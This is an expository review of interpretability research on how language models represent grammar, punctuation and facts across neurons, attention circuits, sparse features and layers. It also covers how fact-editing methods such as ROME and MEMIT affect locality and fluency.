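*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to how punctuation should be classified. It examines neurons' inputs before the nonlinearity. Functions such as gelu turn slightly negative inputs into small negative outputs, which most researchers ignore. In each layer, Kong and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons whose inputs departed most from a bell curve and set only their negative inputs to zero.

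In Llama-3.1-8B, changing this 1% of neurons sharply lowered accuracy on BLiMP and another grammar test, and raised the error rate on eight tests of science, reading and common sense by about 4 percentage points. A control made the same change to the 40% of neurons closest to a bell curve, which raised perplexity by the same amount. The control left grammar largely intact but raised the error rate on the other tests by about 11 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where changing the 1% did more damage than the control.

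Compared with the control, changing the 1% of neurons made the model worse at predicting determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Punctuation therefore seems to depend, as grammar does, on specialised neurons in some of the same layers, more than on whatever the model uses to predict content words, which include most factual answers. But 1% of Llama's neurons is about 4,600, so the ones that matter for punctuation could be different from those that matter for determiners. The punctuation category also covers every mark, so the result is only weak evidence about full stops in particular.

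If punctuation belongs with formal competence, suppressing the neurons for a full stop might change the probability of "those" but should not change that of "Dublin". A change in "Dublin" would count against this view, but the lack of a change in "those" would not, because the grammar circuits in Hanna and colleagues' study had little in common.

### Circuits of attention and feed-forward layers

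Other researchers doubt that any list of feed-forward neurons could account for either kind of knowledge. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the connections that GPT-2 Medium needs to recall a fact. They removed one connection at a time and kept it out if the log probability of the answer barely fell. The remaining circuit was less than 10% of the network and included both attention heads and feed-forward layers. Some heads move information from the subject to the end of the sentence, and others respond to the relation, such as "official language".

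Circuits ranked the right answer among their top ten predictions 73% of the time on average for the items used to build them, compared with 98% for the full model. On new items of the same type, the circuits did slightly better than the model, at 47% against 44%, and random circuits of the same size scored zero. Both the model and the circuit scored zero on new capitals, so that relation can't test how well the circuit handles new items.

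Yao and colleagues also built circuits for what they call linguistic knowledge. These had 230 to 573 connections, compared with 92 to 451 for facts. However, the linguistic items were antonyms and the first and last letters of words, which are facts about words and don't involve syntax. The similarity to factual circuits therefore can't be assumed to extend to grammatical agreement.

Yu and Ananiadou measured how much attention contributes to six kinds of answer, none of them about grammar. They extended the word "neuron" to attention heads, whose output is also a weighted sum of fixed vectors. In Llama-7B, attention led the feed-forward layers by the most when the answer was a language (6.28 against 1.74, in units of log probability) and by less when it was a capital (5.03 against 4.30). The feed-forward layers contributed more than attention when the answer was a number (5.60 against 2.22).

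Switching off the top 200 attention neurons and top 100 feed-forward neurons for each sentence cut the answer's probability by 99.6%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. This drop is much larger than the 29% Dai and colleagues found, partly because many more neurons were switched off, but it suggests that a small share of the network can account for nearly all of an answer's probability if attention neurons are included.

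They also found feed-forward neurons lower in the network that help activate the neurons that promote the answer. Switching off 1,000 of these lower neurons reduced the answer's probability by 95% on average. Few of them had any readable connection to the answer, so a search for neurons that directly promote an answer such as "Dublin" would miss them.

Subject–verb agreement seems to work similarly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reduces agreement in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to 18 feed-forward neurons and one attention head. The head carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position where the model predicts the verb. There, some neurons promote the correct verb form and others seem to suppress it. This circuit was nearly as necessary and sufficient as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons, but it is incomplete because at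 least one other head also carries the subject's number.

A fact and a point of grammar can therefore go through the same stages without sharing neurons. Feed-forward neurons respond to the subject, attention carries the result forward, and later neurons make a particular word more likely. The single-mechanism argument is most plausible as a claim about these shared stages.

Hanna and colleagues found that every feed-forward layer was part of every circuit, for formal and functional tasks alike. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both need it and use different parts of it, which means this finding doesn't establish that the tasks share machinery. When Hanna and colleagues removed the connections common to all tasks, each circuit shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

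They also warn against setting parts of a model to zero, as Yao and colleagues did to find their circuits and Dai and colleagues did to test their neurons. If a component is rarely zero in normal use, zeroing it can disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the component's role. Replacing its activation with one from a similar sentence avoids this.

On the circuit view, suppressing the feed-forward neurons for a full stop should remove only part of the full stop's probability. Also switching off the attention heads that carry information to those neurons that the sentence is complete should lower it further. The probability of a factual answer such as "Dublin" would fall only to the extent that its circuit shares components with the one for the full stop.

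### Features that don't match single neurons

Neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis. A model could represent "plural" or "end of sentence" as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many activations. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) takes this approach, using sparse autoencoders to look for grammatical features that several languages share.

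An invented example with three neurons shows why this matters for suppression. Suppose the model signals that a full stop is due by adding 1 to neurons 1 and 2, and signals that a city is due by adding 1 to neurons 2 and 3:

| Signal | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop due | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| City due | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two signals are separate even though they share neuron 2. Subtracting 1 from neurons 1 and 2 removes the full-stop signal and leaves the other intact. Setting neuron 2 to zero weakens both, which looks like evidence for a shared mechanism. If real models work like this, suppressing full-stop neurons would slightly disturb many unrelated predictions, including "Dublin", while removing the direction that encodes full stops would affect only full stops.

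Attempts to find features dedicated to grammar have had mixed results. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences across 13 areas of grammar. Removing them raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features did, but it often affected grammatical sentences just as much. The features therefore seem to influence how likely sentences are in general, rather than specifically detect errors.

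Researchers also still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work, according to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). The paper tests them on the vector at the full stop after a sentence, looking for features that pair a grammatical role with a word, such as "actor" as the subject. Such a feature would combine syntax and content, so it would fit neither side of the formal–functional distinction.

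Neurons may also be a better unit of analysis than this view implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a circuit in which many individual neurons have readable roles in agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied 57 languages and found that the more similar two languages are in structure, the more units they share for subject–verb agreement. That pattern would be hard to explain if single units had no stable connection to grammar.

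### Do syntax and meaning belong to different layers?

In 2019, two groups, led by Ian Tenney and Ganesh Jawahar, reported that BERT handles syntax in lower layers than meaning. Dai and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they found facts near the top. Niu and colleagues reject this division because the neurons they found for determiners are also near the top. They point out that Meng and colleagues located facts in the middle of the network, and argue that layers are a poor way to separate syntax from facts.

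The findings disagree partly because the methods measure different things. The 2019 studies relied largely on probing, in which researchers train a classifier to read some property from a layer's vectors. Researchers use attribution instead to find neurons that affect the output at the blank. Both findings could be correct, since BERT could detect in a low layer that "horses" is plural and use this near the top to make "those" a more likely prediction.

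*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement in sentences that put a phrase between the subject and the verb. Neurons in the middle layers encode whether the noun is singular or plural at the subject and the preposition after it. Neurons in very late layers encode which form the verb should take at the last word before the verb. Someone who searched only that last position would conclude that agreement happens in very late layers.

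*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, were best for recovering how words group into phrases, so even probing doesn't always locate syntax in the lowest layers.

Among the newer studies, Kong and colleagues give the most support to the older view. They disrupted four of Llama's layers at a time and found that the early layers mattered most for grammar. Disrupting only the first four raised the error rate by 20% for words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context. But damage to an early layer passes through all the later ones, and that alone could explain the larger effect. Han and colleagues found neurons for language, but not for reasoning, in the early layers. In the middle and late layers they found both, with little overlap between them. So grammar does seem to start earlier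 in these models, but it continues into the later layers.

### Side effects of editing facts

If facts and grammar share neurons, changing a fact could damage the model's grammar. ROME shows how. It changes W₂, so that the layer's output for a token with activations m becomes

m W₂ + (m · u) d

where u is chosen to match the edited subject and d pushes the output towards the new answer. If m · u is 1 for the edited subject and 0.05 for some other text, that text receives 5% of the change. After a hundred edits, it receives a small part of a hundred changes.

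The damage does build up. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports these scores for ROME in Llama-2-7B, where locality measures how well unrelated answers survive:

| Number of edits | Edits that worked | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 96.0 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 33.8 | 10.3 |

Editing can also harm fluency. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives examples from a model after 1,000 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once. When asked to continue a sentence about the language Louis Bonaparte spoke, the model repeated "Dutch language" over and over. In another case, it repeated a complete, grammatical sentence about an ambassador, which shows that a model can lose fluency but keep its grammar.

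Such collapses aren't inevitable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a version of MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in a text's missing words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The models' fluency did not systematically decline with up to 2,000 edits.

The usual measure of fluency after a model is edited can't detect most grammatical damage. It is based on the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when a text repeats itself. "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses" each contain three different word pairs, so they get the same score. A model could lose agreement after every edit without any change in this measure. Running BLiMP before and after the edits would reveal the loss.
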